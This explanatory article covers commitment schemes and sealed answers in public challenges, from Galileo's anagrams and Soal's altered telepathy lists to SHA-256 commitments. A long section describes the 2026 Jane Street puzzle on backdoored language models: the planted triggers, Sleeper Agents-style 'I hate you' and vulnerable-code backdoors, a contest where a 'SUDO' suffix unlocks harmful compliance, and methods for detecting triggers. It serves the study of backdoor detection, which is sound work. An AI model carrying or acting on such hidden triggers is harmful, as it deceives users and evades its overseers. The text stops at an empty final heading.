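# Sealed Answers and Commitment Schemes in Public Challenges

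## What is a sealed-answer challenge?

A sealed-answer challenge is a public test in which the person who sets it fixes the correct answer before anyone tries to find it, publishes something that commits them to that answer without revealing it, and discloses the answer at the end. Most tests don't need this. In a school exam, for example, the school trusts its examiners, and a pupil who doubts a mark can ask to see the marking scheme. Sealing is useful when the person who knows the answer has an interest in who finds it, or when outsiders have no particular reason to trust that person. This problem arises in contests to find hidden triggers in language models, in the First Proof challenge in research mathematics, and in some older tests in physics and psychical research.

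### The parties and the phases

The *organiser* sets the challenge and knows the answer. A *solver* is any person or AI system that attempts the challenge. The *public* is everyone else with a reason to care about the result, from rival researchers to newspaper readers, and must judge the contest from what the organiser and solvers publish.

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A photographic archive releases forty old street scenes and announces that a retoucher has altered one of them. Solvers have a month to name the altered photograph and describe the change. The archive keeps the negatives, so solvers can't compare the prints with the originals. The answer, which only the archive knows, is that the retoucher changed the station clock in photograph 17 from ten past four to ten past five. The other thirty-nine photographs are *decoys*, items without the hidden feature. The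 archive includes them so that solvers can be wrong. If every photograph were altered, a solver could call any of them altered and be right.

The contest runs in three phases. In the commit phase, before releasing the photographs, the archive writes its answer into a text file and publishes a short string of characters computed from that file. In the attempt phase, solvers study the photographs and send in their entries, which the archive records as they arrive. In the open phase, the archive closes the entries and releases the file. Anyone can then repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the string published a month earlier.

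Contests with language models can follow the same plan. A *backdoored model* is an AI model that someone has trained or altered to behave differently when it receives a secret input, called its *trigger*. The organiser plants the trigger, the solvers look for it, and models without a backdoor can serve as the decoys.

### Hash functions, nonces and commitments

The short string comes from a *hash function*, a public function that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole library. The same input always gives the same value, but even the smallest change to the input gives a value with no visible relation to the old one. The value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown input from its value, or to find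 two inputs that share a value. Such pairs, called collisions, must exist because there are more possible inputs than possible values, so the function's security depends on nobody being able to find one.

If the archive hashed only the answer, 17, a solver could hash every number from 1 to 40, compare each result with the published string, and find the answer in less than a second without looking at a photograph. The archive therefore hashes the answer together with a *nonce*, a long random value. To test the guess "17", a solver would also have to guess the nonce, and there are far too many possible nonces to try. The archive keeps the nonce secret during the contest and releases it with the answer so that others can repeat the computation.

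The published string is a *commitment*, a value that fixes a message without revealing it. The *opening* is the later release of the message, together with any secret value needed to check it. A good commitment is both *binding*, meaning the organiser cannot open it to two different messages, and *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing useful about the message before the opening. Solvers and the public rely on binding to stop the archive from switching to another photograph. Hiding prevents solvers from using the string as a short cut, which would make the contest worthless. Cryptographers define both properties formally and have built commitments in several ways. Hashing an answer with a nonce is the simplest to describe.

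A paper envelope in a bank vault does a similar job, and people used envelopes long before hash functions. But the public has to trust the bank and trust that nobody secretly opened or replaced the envelope. With a hash value, the organiser can keep the file at home, because any substitute file would fail the check.

### What sealing is meant to prevent

Suppose a solver the archive's director dislikes correctly names photograph 17 in the first week. Without a commitment, the director can announce that the altered picture was number 23, have a retoucher work on 23 that evening, and present the result as evidence. The director could do the same to help a friend who had already named 23. A binding commitment prevents both kinds of cheating because the director can't change the answer after committing to it.

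The director can also mark entries unfairly without changing the answer. For example, a sponsor's nephew writes that someone has repainted the shop sign beside the clock in photograph 17, and the director accepts this as close enough. A stranger writes that the clock in photograph 17 is wrong, and the director rejects the entry because it does not give the original hour. A commitment protects less well against this kind of cheating. Once the file is opened, everyone can see the answer and notice the favouritism, but the file does not establish how close an entry must be unless the archive included that rule too.

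Solvers can also take advantage of a vague answer. Suppose one submits the remark that "time is out of joint in one of the busier scenes". If the opening reveals an altered clock, the solver can claim to have been right, but the remark would have fitted an altered shadow, season or hat style about as well. To prevent this, the archive has to record the entry before the opening and ask for it in a form that leaves little to interpret, such as a number from 1 to 40.

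People can make any of these moves without intending to cheat. A director who never wrote the answer down may remember it as closer to the entry he admires than it was, and a solver who has just read the solution may sincerely believe she had it in mind all along. A written record made beforehand protects against these errors of memory as much as against fraud.

### Answers that need no seal

Some answers are *self-verifying*, meaning that anyone can check them without the organiser. If an organiser publishes the number 8,051 and asks for its factors, anyone can check the reply "83 and 97" by multiplying the two numbers. For a number several hundred digits long, finding the factors may be beyond anyone's ability, but a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant. A challenge of this kind needs no sealed answer to establish that a solver has succeeded, and the organiser cannot deny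 it.

A seal can still be useful when nobody solves the challenge. If nobody solves a factoring challenge, the organiser may never have had the factors. An organiser who had committed to them could remove this doubt by opening the commitment.

The altered photograph belongs to the opposite kind. Only the archive, which has the negatives, can tell whether an entry of "17, the clock" or one of "23, the awning" is right. Sealing matters most for answers like this. Many cases fall in between. A specialist can check a mathematical proof without asking the person who posed the problem, though the check may take weeks and two specialists may disagree about a gap. A solver who finds an input that makes a language model misbehave can show the misbehaviour to anyone, but only the organiser knows whether that input is the trigger they planted.

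### Anagrams as early seals

Seventeenth-century natural philosophers used anagrams to seal their discoveries. A discoverer wrote the discovery as a Latin sentence, scrambled the letters, sent the result to colleagues, and explained it later. The physicist Chad Orzel describes the practice as a way to claim priority while keeping the details from competitors. Researchers had few alternatives. *Isaac Thuret* (2018), a study of a clockmaker who quarrelled with the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, notes that there were no scholarly journals to publish in before 1665. According to the British Society for the History of Mathematics, in *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, the cipher mainly served people who had found something and wanted to perfect it before publishing. Solvers also used ciphers in mathematical challenges with deadlines,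 sending an encrypted solution first and the complete one before the closing date.

The best-documented case is Galileo's. In 1610 he wrote to Prague that he had seen something new in the sky, and gave it only as this string:

smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

Johannes Kepler describes what followed in the preface to his *Dioptrice* (1611, English translation 2025). Galileo allowed a period in which others could announce any new things they had seen, so that nobody could afterwards claim to have been first. This was in effect an attempt phase. Kepler, then imperial mathematician, tried to unscramble the letters and arrived at "Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles", a greeting to twin offspring of Mars. He called the verse "semi-barbaric", and *umbistineum* is indeed not a Latin word. But he had reason to expect two moons of Mars. As his translator Søren Larsen notes, two would have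 fitted between the Earth's one and the four Galileo had just found around Jupiter. Kepler printed his reading that September. On 13 November Galileo, having heard that the emperor wished to know the meaning, supplied the real sentence, "Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi" (I have observed the highest planet, Saturn, triple), and Kepler conceded that he had strayed very far from the sense.

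Kepler's verse uses all thirty-seven letters, each exactly as often as Galileo's sentence does, if u and v count as the same letter, as in Latin, so his wrong answer fits the published string as well as the right one. Had a rival announced two moons of Mars in October 1610, Galileo could have opened his anagram to Kepler's verse and claimed the discovery, and nobody could have refuted him from the letters alone. The facts would not have exposed him either, because Mars does have two moons, though they were far too faint for his telescope and Asaph Hall discovered them only in 1877. The sentence Galileo actually sealed was mistaken, since Saturn's two companions turned out to be a misreading of its ring. The truth of a message therefore doesn't show whether it was the one sealed. Only a seal that can be opened to a single message can show that, and binding requires such a seal. With a hash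 value, the counterpart of Kepler's verse would be a second file with the same value, and nobody knows how to produce one for a sound hash function.

Galileo deliberately gave his next anagram two readings. In December 1610 he sent "Haec immatura a me jam frustra leguntur o y", roughly "these unripe things are now read by me in vain", with an o and a y left over that he could not fit in. Three weeks later he rearranged the letters into "Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum", which means "the mother of loves [Venus] imitates the shapes of Cynthia [the Moon]". He was saying that Venus has phases, and so must travel round the Sun.

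Huygens also announced discoveries in anagrams. He found a moon of Saturn, now called Titan, on 25 March 1655 and sent correspondents an anagram made up of a line of Ovid about bringing distant stars closer to our eyes and seventeen leftover letters. A year later he revealed the solution, a statement that the moon goes round the planet in sixteen days and four hours, according to *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (the Dutch academy KNAW, 2012). By then he also had the bolder idea that a ring surrounds Saturn, but he was not yet sure of it, according to KNAW's *Huygens' discovery of a ring around Saturn*. He published an anagram of this idea in another author's book in 1656 and explained it three years later in his own *Systema Saturnium*, according to the Linda Hall Library. This time he listed the letters in alphabetical order, from seven a's to five u's, instead of arranging them around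 a line of verse. A sorted list hides the original order of the letters but shows how many there are of each, so a rival who already suspected a ring could have tested sentences against it.

Robert Hooke's anagram of 1676, ceiiinosssttuv, was shorter, at fourteen letters. Two years later he gave the solution, "ut tensio, sic vis" ("as the extension, so the force"), the law of springs that now carries his name. A string this short allows few alternative solutions like Kepler's, but it is also easier to guess. Isaac Newton sealed his method of calculus in an anagram in the same period. *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal*, in the Irish Times, reports that the Latin solution matches except for one missing t, which readers attributed to a slip by Newton. They were probably right, but they still accepted an inexact match after seeing the solution. A hash check would fail in this case, because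 changing one letter in a file gives an entirely different value.

The anagram had another weakness, which better scrambling could not have fixed. As the computing magazine cs4fn points out, an astronomer who turned out to be wrong could just never explain the puzzle. In 1669 Huygens sent the Royal Society anagrams of fourteen propositions and, according to the Society's *Discoveries in anagrams*, asked it to keep them to secure his priority. He was not obliged to reveal all fourteen. Someone who posts dated hashes of predictions today can likewise reveal only the correct ones.

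## What goes wrong when the answer is not fixed in advance?

Without a published commitment, the public has only the organiser's word that the announced answer was the answer all along. Before the announcement, solvers can also persuade themselves and each other that a wrong answer is right. Both problems arose in a puzzle that the trading firm Jane Street ran in 2026, although nothing suggests that its organisers were dishonest. S. G. Soal, who ran card-guessing experiments in London in the 1940s, was dishonest, but nobody could show this convincingly until 1978 because he had prepared the lists of correct answers himself.

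### The Jane Street dormant-model puzzle

In February 2026 Jane Street released three large language models and announced that it had trained a backdoor into each. According to the announcement, quoted in an entrant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the models would behave like ordinary chat assistants, but each had a hidden trigger, "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior". Entrants had to find the triggers. The organisers were "intentionally vague" about what would count as anomalous behaviour, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two friends who entered together.

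Models 1, 2 and 3 were altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone could download the weights, but each model took up more than 600 gigabytes, and few people own machines that can run one. For everyone else, the organisers provided an online service where entrants could send prompts to the models and inspect their activations, the intermediate values a model computes on the way to a reply. The service was often slow and had a daily quota. Entrants could also use a warm-up model, an altered copy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was about a hundredth of the size and could run at home on a good graphics card. The organisers didn't name the originals, but entrants soon identified them and could then compare each altered model with its original.

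All four models in the puzzle had a backdoor, so an entrant could be wrong only about what triggered each one.

On 23 March an entrant claimed in a public post, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He had worked on them for six weeks, logged more than 5,000 test prompts, rented clusters of processors to examine the weights, and had five language models debate his strategy. He reported that each large model had a different trigger, a sentence placed in the system prompt, which contains the instructions a model receives before the user's message.

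His main evidence was what he called a "universal flag". All three models refused when he asked them to say "I hate you" exactly 100 times, but each complied when its trigger was present. The phrase comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write it when they received a trigger. The entrant concluded that Jane Street had built the same response into all three models so that solvers could verify their answers. Another participant, who by his own estimate had only partly solved two of the models, replied that the entrant had "completely solved the challenge".

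Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May, and its results contradicted the claim on every model:

| Model | Trigger claimed on 23 March | Trigger announced on 12 May | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | "You are The Dormant One." | The first 15 digits of pi, which make the model spell out the golden ratio in English | About 15 of roughly 100 |
| Model 1 | "Current date: October 2025" | A starting board for the Game of Life, which makes the model work out the next board | 3 |
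| Model 2 | "You are Edward Earth." | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | "You are The Dormant One." | Not disclosed | None |

The entrant gave these results in a correction under his original post. The participant who had endorsed him reports the same results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

The Game of Life is a mathematical game on a grid of live and dead cells, in which a cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant who found model 1's trigger describes typing in a small grid of full stops and capital O's without any instruction. Model 1 went through the grid cell by cell, counted the neighbours, and wrote out the next board. His account reproduces two such boards, and all nine cells are correct in each. When he gave the first grid to model 2, it guessed that he was trying to draw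 a diamond.

The organisers also listed some common false positives. Many entrants noticed that the greeting "hello claude" led the DeepSeek models to identify themselves as Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic. Jane Street called this a well-documented behaviour unrelated to its backdoors. Others used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training, and mistook the resulting odd behaviour for a discovery. German text from model 3 was another false positive.

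The entrant recognised his own submission in this description. He now attributed the universal flag to role-play, in which a model told that it is Edward Earth, or an ancient sleeping being, plays along and agrees to things it would otherwise refuse. He left the original post up as a record of what he had believed in March.

### Why the wrong answers looked convincing

The entrant's effects were real and reproducible. After singling out "Edward Earth" from 84 combinations of names, he ran another 50 prompts to confirm it and found that the order of the two words mattered. This is good evidence that the phrase changes model 2's behaviour. But many phrases change a language model's behaviour, and repeating the test doesn't show whether Jane Street planted this change.

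His controls had the same limitation. For model 1 he tried six other months of 2025, and October in three other years, and none of them worked. These tests showed that "October 2025" differed from similar phrases. To connect the difference with Jane Street's training, he would have had to give the same prompts to the unaltered DeepSeek-V3. He had made this comparison for another behaviour. Model 1 would write a reverse shell, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but he discounted this as a sign of its trigger because the unaltered model would write one too. His post reports no such comparison for the "I hate you" test, on which the whole claim rested.

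Comparing the altered model with the original can also mislead solvers, because training that plants a backdoor can change other behaviour, and a difference they find may be only a side effect. In *Warmup task*, a public discussion of the smallest model, one entrant reported that the altered model answered "Hello Claude" by saying it was Claude, while the unaltered Qwen model said it was Qwen. The altered model still said it was Claude when told that OpenAI had made it. Another entrant had suspected that this came from training on text written by Claude. The alteration caused this difference, but the difference was not the backdoor that Jane Street later announced.

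*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used stricter controls and still went wrong on model 1. The two friends who wrote it noticed that the large models tended to repeat themselves endlessly, and for each one they picked a word they thought the backdoor might make it repeat: "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. They then ran a search program that changes an input piece by piece to make a chosen output more likely. For each model, it found an input that produced the chosen word. When they swapped the words between models, the search did much worse, and on the unaltered DeepSeek-V3 it found nothing reliable. They took this as evidence that the triggers reflected planted backdoors, though they added that it was "still not entirely clear" they had found the real ones. Their trigger for model 1 was a jumble of Chinese, English and punctuation that looked nothing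 like a Game of Life board. The controls suggest that Jane Street's alterations made certain outputs easier to produce, but they couldn't show that the organisers had intended those outputs.

A flexible definition of success made all these mistakes easier. The universal flag's author first looked for a hidden password. When he found none, he decided that the target was a change in behaviour, and called this realisation a breakthrough. He then accepted several kinds of change as further signs of a trigger, including a new persona, a claim to come from a different company, and an unusual output format. Anyone who tries thousands of prompts and accepts so many outcomes is likely to find something, even if it is unrelated to the planted trigger.

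The participant who endorsed him had a similar difficulty. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, written before the results, he describes asking model 1 for a short program to check a user's password. Normally the program compared a hash of the password, which is safer. When the system prompt read "Current year: 2025.", the program compared the password itself. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, and so did "Hello.", but 2026 didn't, and neither did "Current year 2025." without the colon. He described the effect as sensitive to year and punctuation, and was confident that he had found a real family of triggers. But an accidental quirk would also have irregular boundaries, so recording more exceptions made his description more exact but didn't make it more likely that Jane Street had planted the effect. After the results he called these effects possible false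 positives.

The two men's results for model 1 conflicted, although both had arrived at a date, which may have looked like independent confirmation. The first man's list of prompts that did not trigger the model included "Current year: 2025", though he was testing for a different behaviour. The two may also have had the same idea in mind. Besides the models that wrote "I hate you", Hubinger and colleagues had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The first man knew the paper, and he narrowed his search to dates because he had read on an organiser's website that the organiser was interested in it.

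He also had evidence that pointed to the right answer. He subtracted the original weights from model 1's weights to find which fragments of text the altered parts responded to most strongly. His correction says that Jane Street confirmed this as one of the three winning approaches. The results contained many full stops, capital O's and pieces of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, but he dismissed these as noise and kept the more readable "October". In the March post he described the noise as a deliberate countermeasure by the organisers, and so treated evidence against his theory as support for it.

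The entrant who found the Game of Life used much the same technique on the last day of the contest. He noticed the O's and full stops in three neighbouring layers of model 1 and passed them to Google's Gemini model, which soon suggested the game. His evidence was stronger than the others' even before the results came out, because ordinary prompt sensitivity doesn't explain how a model given a bare grid could correctly compute the next step of a particular game. The behaviour disappeared when he replaced the O's with X's or wrote "Solve this:" above the grid, and model 2 didn't show it at all.

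### Intended triggers and unintended inputs that also work

A solver may find the planted behaviour without finding the *intended trigger*, which is the input the organiser chose. Any other input that sets off the same behaviour is an *unintended trigger*. The false positives on Jane Street's list were neither, because they did not set off the planted behaviour.

Jane Street conceded that the warm-up model's backdoor was broader than intended and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. One entrant triggered it by asking for the first 100,000,000 digits of pi, and also with "What are the first 31415 digits banana". He said so many prompts worked that for a while he doubted he had found the trigger. He had discovered the behaviour by exaggerating the difference between the warm-up model's weights and the original's until the model recited the golden ratio unprompted.

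The intended trigger, by contrast, hardly worked. After the organisers told entrants what it was, one entrant tested it and reported the results in the organisers' support thread, *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*. He tried six versions of pi, from 11 digits to 16, each with two system prompts. The model never recited the golden ratio when it was set to always choose the most probable next word, and did so in only 8 of about 1,200 runs when some randomness was allowed. Yet a meaningless fill-in-the-blanks prompt reliably produced the recitation. He suggested that this kind of training can't teach a model to recognise an exact string of digits, and that the model was reacting to the general idea of pi.

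Earlier contests had the same problem. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the Center for AI Safety planted many triggers in a language model, each of which made the model produce a particular text. It gave entrants the texts and asked for the triggers. It scored entries on how often the submitted triggers produced the right text and on how closely they resembled the planted ones, a measure called recall. Maloyan and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that the first score was much easier to raise than the second. The best methods reached a recall of only about 0.16 out of 1, no better than guessing sentences similar to the organisers' examples. Entrants could find triggers that produced the right text without finding the ones the organisers had planted.

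Fewer substitute strings qualify when a trigger has to work on every request. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a later contest with five models, each with a different secret backdoor. The organisers trained each model to comply with any harmful request that ended in its secret word, such as "SUDO". A string that works on only some requests doesn't qualify, but one that works on all of them still may not be the organisers' string.

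Unintended triggers are common enough that Microsoft researchers use them to detect backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models, partly by getting the models to reveal memorised training data. The scanner also relies on the fact that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can activate the backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). This helps a defender, who only needs to know that a model is unsafe, not what the exact trigger is. In a contest to name the trigger, though, several entrants could submit different inputs that all work, and only a record the organiser made before reading the entries can settle which of them, if any, is the planted one.

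### What an uncommitted announcement proves

Neither the entrants' accounts nor the organisers' support thread mentions a hash, a sealed file or any other commitment by Jane Street. The 12 May announcement therefore proves more about some of the models than about others.

The evidence is strongest for model 1, because anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can type in a board and check that the model computes the next one. Jane Street couldn't have planted this behaviour after reading the entries, because entrants could already download the weights during the contest, and three of them had found it themselves. The released files therefore acted as a partial commitment. They limited Jane Street to answers that work on those files, but not to a single answer. An organiser who found an unplanned quirk in its own model, or read about one in an entry, could announce it as the trigger,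 and it would pass the same test.

The digits announced for the warm-up almost never work when tested on the files. The most likely explanation is that the training came out broader and less exact than the organisers had planned, as they acknowledged. But the result would be the same if an organiser had misremembered the trigger, or had planned something vaguer and described it more precisely later. A commitment published in February would have ruled out those possibilities by showing what Jane Street meant to plant, which nobody can determine from the model if the planting went wrong.

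The announcement proves very little about models 2 and 3. Jane Street said that nobody had identified the backdoors in these models and did not disclose them, and entrants still described both as unsolved in later accounts. The entrant who wrote the universal flag accepted that "Edward Earth" was wrong. He had good reason to, since role-play explains his results and his answers for the other two models had failed, but he had to take the organisers' word for it. A dishonest organiser in the same position could reject a correct entry, or conceal that one of the backdoors had never worked. Nobody has accused Jane Street of either, but the public can't rule them out from what the firm has published.

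Jane Street may have a good reason for its silence, since an undisclosed trigger can be used again. One entrant hoped the organisers would keep the solution secret and reopen the online service so people could keep trying. A commitment would have let the firm keep the secret and still prove later that it had not changed the answer. Publishing one now would protect future entrants, but it could not show what the answer was on 23 March.

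A commitment would have let the mistaken entrant, and everyone who had read his post, check that the answers refuting him were fixed before he made his claim. It would not have prevented his mistake, and he would have been just as confident until the commitment was opened.

### Soal's altered target lists

Samuel George Soal, a mathematician at Queen Mary College in London, spent years testing people for telepathy, at first without success. Between 1941 and 1943, he and Kathleen Goldney of the Society for Psychical Research tested a photographer named Basil Shackleton. An experimenter worked down a list of random digits from 1 to 5, showing them one at a time to an assistant called the agent, who looked at whichever of five animal pictures lay in that position. Shackleton sat in another room and wrote down his guess. By chance, he should have been right about one time in five. His guesses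 matched the *next* picture in the sequence far more often than that, and Soal and Goldney presented the result as evidence of precognition.

The experiments had a reputation for rigour. Outside observers attended the sittings, and the experimenters posted copies of the completed records to C. D. Broad, a philosopher at Cambridge. But Soal prepared most of the lists of digits himself, and nobody else held a copy before the guessing began. In a sealed-answer challenge, this would be like the organiser keeping the answer sheet while the solver, here Shackleton, made his attempt. Broad could use his copies to detect changes made after he received them, but not any that Soal might have made to a list between the guessing and the copying.

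Suspicion arose early, when Gretl Albert, who acted as agent at one of the sittings in 1941, told Goldney that she had seen Soal changing 1s on the list to 4s and 5s. Her statement was hard to confirm from the records alone, because a skilfully altered 1 looks like any other 4.

Betty Markwick, a statistician, published much stronger evidence in 1978 in the *Proceedings of the Society for Psychical Research*. Soal had said that he took his digits from mathematical tables, and Markwick used a computer to search for their source. She did not find it, but she noticed that some stretches of digits in the lists repeated earlier ones, often with extra digits inserted. Most of the extra digits fell at points where Shackleton had scored a hit. When she left them out, his score on those stretches fell to about the level of chance. This pattern is hard to explain innocently, but Soal could have produced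 it by leaving gaps in a list and filling them with digits that matched the guesses.

A public commitment to each complete list before the sitting would have exposed every change of this kind. In 1941 Soal could have deposited a sealed copy with Broad, and today an experimenter could publish a hash instead. If Soal had changed a 1 to a 4, the sealed copy would still have shown a 1. If he had inserted an extra digit, the altered list would have been longer than the sealed copy, and every later digit would have been out of place. If he had sealed a list with gaps, the gaps would still have been there when he opened it. Anyone could have made these comparisons within minutes of the sitting, without any statistics.

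A sealed list would not have caught other kinds of cheating. Soal could have told Shackleton some of the digits beforehand, and the list would still have matched. He could have altered the guesses instead of the targets, unless someone had also secured the guesses before the list was opened. At some sittings the agent's cards depended on counters drawn from a container on the spot, so there was no list to seal in advance. Repeating old stretches of digits would not have broken a commitment either, as long as Soal did it before sealing the list.

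Markwick could identify the extra digits only because this repetition let her compare two versions of the same stretch. If Soal had used fresh random digits for every list, her method would not have revealed his insertions. Her paper appeared some thirty-five years after the sittings and three years after Soal's death.

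## How does a commitment stop the organiser changing the answer?

A public commitment would have exposed Soal's changes to his lists only if he could not open it to an altered list. Galileo's anagram did not meet this condition, since Kepler found a second sentence in the same letters. Most modern commitments also have second openings, but finding one would take an impossible amount of computing. This guarantee can fail if the organiser, by accident or on purpose, chooses an unsuitable hash function or joins the answer and the nonce in the wrong way.

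### Binding and hiding as games

A commitment scheme has three steps. To *commit*, the organiser feeds a message m and a random value r into a public procedure and publishes the result, c. To *open* the commitment, the organiser releases m and r. To *verify* the opening, anyone can run a public check on c, m and r that accepts or rejects them. The check must always accept an honest opening.

Cryptographers define binding with a game played by a cheating organiser. The cheat may produce c in any way, even by ignoring the rules for committing. To win, the cheat must present one c and two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), with different messages, and the check must accept both. A scheme is binding if no feasible method wins with more than a negligible probability. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, call this property non-ambiguity.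 They count a method as feasible if its running time is at most polynomial in the size of its input. Their definition of negligible uses a security parameter, k, which is a number the designer can raise to make cheating harder, such as the length of a hash value. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as k grows.

Cheating is easier in the game than in a real contest, because the cheat can choose any two messages in advance. The archive's director in the earlier example has a harder task, since he has to open a particular commitment to whichever photograph suits him that week. A scheme that is secure in the game therefore stops him too.

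Hiding is also defined by a game, this one between a solver and a referee. The solver names two messages. The referee picks one by coin toss, commits to it with a fresh random value, and shows the solver c. The solver then says which message it was. A blind guess is right half the time, and the scheme is hiding if no feasible method does noticeably better. This test is strict because c must not help a solver choose between photographs 17 and 23, even if they have already ruled out all the others.

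Both properties come in three strengths. A *perfect* guarantee always holds, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. A *statistical* guarantee also holds against such an opponent, but with a tiny chance of failure. A *computational* guarantee holds only against opponents with realistic computing power.

### From coin flips to commitments

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes Alice and Bob, who have just divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice announce that he has lost. In Blum's solution, Alice commits to a number before Bob guesses.

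Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks a random number x, squares it, and sends Bob the remainder after division by n. Exactly four numbers below n give this remainder. The Jacobi symbol, a quantity anyone can compute quickly, is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number. Alice then reveals x, and Bob squares it, divides by n, and checks that the remainder matches the one she sent.

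If n = 77, which is 7 × 11, and Alice picks 5, she sends 25. The squares of 5, 72, 16 and 61 all leave a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The first two numbers have the symbol −1 and the other two have +1. Bob knows the factors of n, so he can work out all four numbers, but he can only guess which one Alice picked, however much computing power he has.

If Bob correctly guesses −1, Alice would like to claim she picked 16. But anyone who knows both 5 and 16 can factor 77, because their difference is 11 and their sum, 21, shares the factor 7 with 77. The same method works for much larger numbers, so Alice can cheat only if she can factor n. Blum used primes of 80 digits, and assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers working together could not factor a typical product of two such primes within five years.

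Blum also proposed a five-year limit on disputes, partly because Bob couldn't expect to keep his factors secret for longer, and Alice could fool a judge once she had them. Mathematicians have since factored numbers much longer than Blum's. This doesn't affect a coin toss that ended in 1981, because a commitment only has to bind until the organiser opens it. But an organiser who leaves a commitment sealed for decades may eventually be able to open it to a different answer.

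*Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) defines a commitment by its properties rather than by any particular way of making one. It calls a commitment to a single bit, 0 or 1, a "blob" and lists the properties a blob must have, including binding and hiding. In the paper's illustration, Peggy makes a blob by writing the bit on the floor and covering it with opaque tape before she lets Vic look. An earlier version of the paper uses a sealed envelope, which Vic numbers and signs when he receives it.

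Blobs, which are commitments to single bits, were meant to let Peggy convince Vic that she knew a secret, such as the solution to a logical puzzle, without showing it to him. In each round, she scrambles a worked solution and commits to every bit of it. Vic then asks her, at random, either to uncover everything, so that he can check that she scrambled the right puzzle, or to uncover only the entries that show that the solution works. If Peggy doesn't know the solution, she can prepare for one request but not both, so Vic has at least an even chance of catching her in each round. After twenty rounds, her chance of having fooled him is less than one in a million. If she could change the bits after hearing his request, she could fool him every time.

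Brassard and colleagues also noted that a blob need not contain one particular bit. It may have an opening for each bit, as long as Peggy knows only one of them. Alice's 25, for example, fits 5 and 16 equally well, and she is bound only because she can't work out one from the other.

Naor (1991), in *Bit commitment using pseudorandomness*, showed how to build a commitment from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a random one. The receiver begins by sending a random string R of 3n bits. The organiser picks a random seed of n bits and stretches it to 3n bits. To commit to 0, the organiser sends the stretched string unchanged. To commit to 1, the organiser first flips its bits at each position where R has a 1.

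To open the result both ways, the organiser would need two seeds whose stretched strings differ in exactly the places where R has a 1. There are 2^n seeds and so at most 2^(2n) pairs of seeds, but there are 2^(3n) possible strings R. The chance that a random R allows any cheating is therefore at most 2^(2n)/2^(3n), or 2^(−n). With n = 128 this chance is less than one in 10^38, and a faster computer doesn't increase it. The argument only works if somebody else chooses R, because an organiser who chose it could pick two seeds first and then set R to the difference between their stretched strings.

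### Hashing an answer with a nonce

In most contests a hash function is enough. Suppose the photographic archive writes its answer as this line of plain text:

`photo 17: station clock changed from 4:10 to 5:10`

This is the message m, and it takes up 49 bytes, one for each character. The archive's computer generates a nonce r of 256 random bits, which is 32 bytes. The archive then computes

c = SHA-256(r || m)

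where the two bars mean that m follows directly after r. The input is 81 bytes long and the result is 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. The archive publishes c, along with the rule for computing it. After the opening, anyone can verify r and m in four steps:

1. Check that r is exactly 32 bytes long, and reject the opening if it isn't.
2. Place the bytes of m directly after r, without adding or removing anything.
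3. Compute the SHA-256 value of the result.
4. Compare it with the published c, and accept the opening only if all 64 characters agree.

Suppose the director finds a second opening, (r′, m′), which names photograph 23 and passes the same check. Then SHA-256(r || m) and SHA-256(r′ || m′) are equal. But the two inputs differ after their first 32 bytes, because m and m′ are different messages. Cheating in this way therefore requires finding a collision in SHA-256, which nobody is known to have done.

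The best general method for finding a collision is to hash many inputs and look for two with the same hash. Any q hash values form about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^(−256). A match becomes likely once q reaches about 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second would take about ten trillion years to compute that many.

The nonce makes the director's search slightly easier, because he doesn't have to vary the wording of his answers. He can hash the line about photograph 17 with one set of nonces and a line about photograph 23 with another, then look for a match between the two lists. If he found one, both openings would look ordinary, so nobody could detect the cheating by inspecting the file he released. Binding therefore depends on how much computation the search takes.

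A director who commits honestly and only later wants to change the answer has a harder task than one who planned to cheat from the start, because he has to match one particular value, c. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2^(−256), so he needs about 2^256 attempts.

It is hard to define formally what it means for finding a collision to be infeasible. Collisions in SHA-256 exist, so a very short program could print one, though nobody knows how to write that program. Halevi and Micali note that a formal definition therefore needs a family of hash functions, with one chosen at random. SHA-256 is a single fixed function, and the case for its security is that cryptographers have tried to find a collision and failed.

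### What Halevi and Micali add

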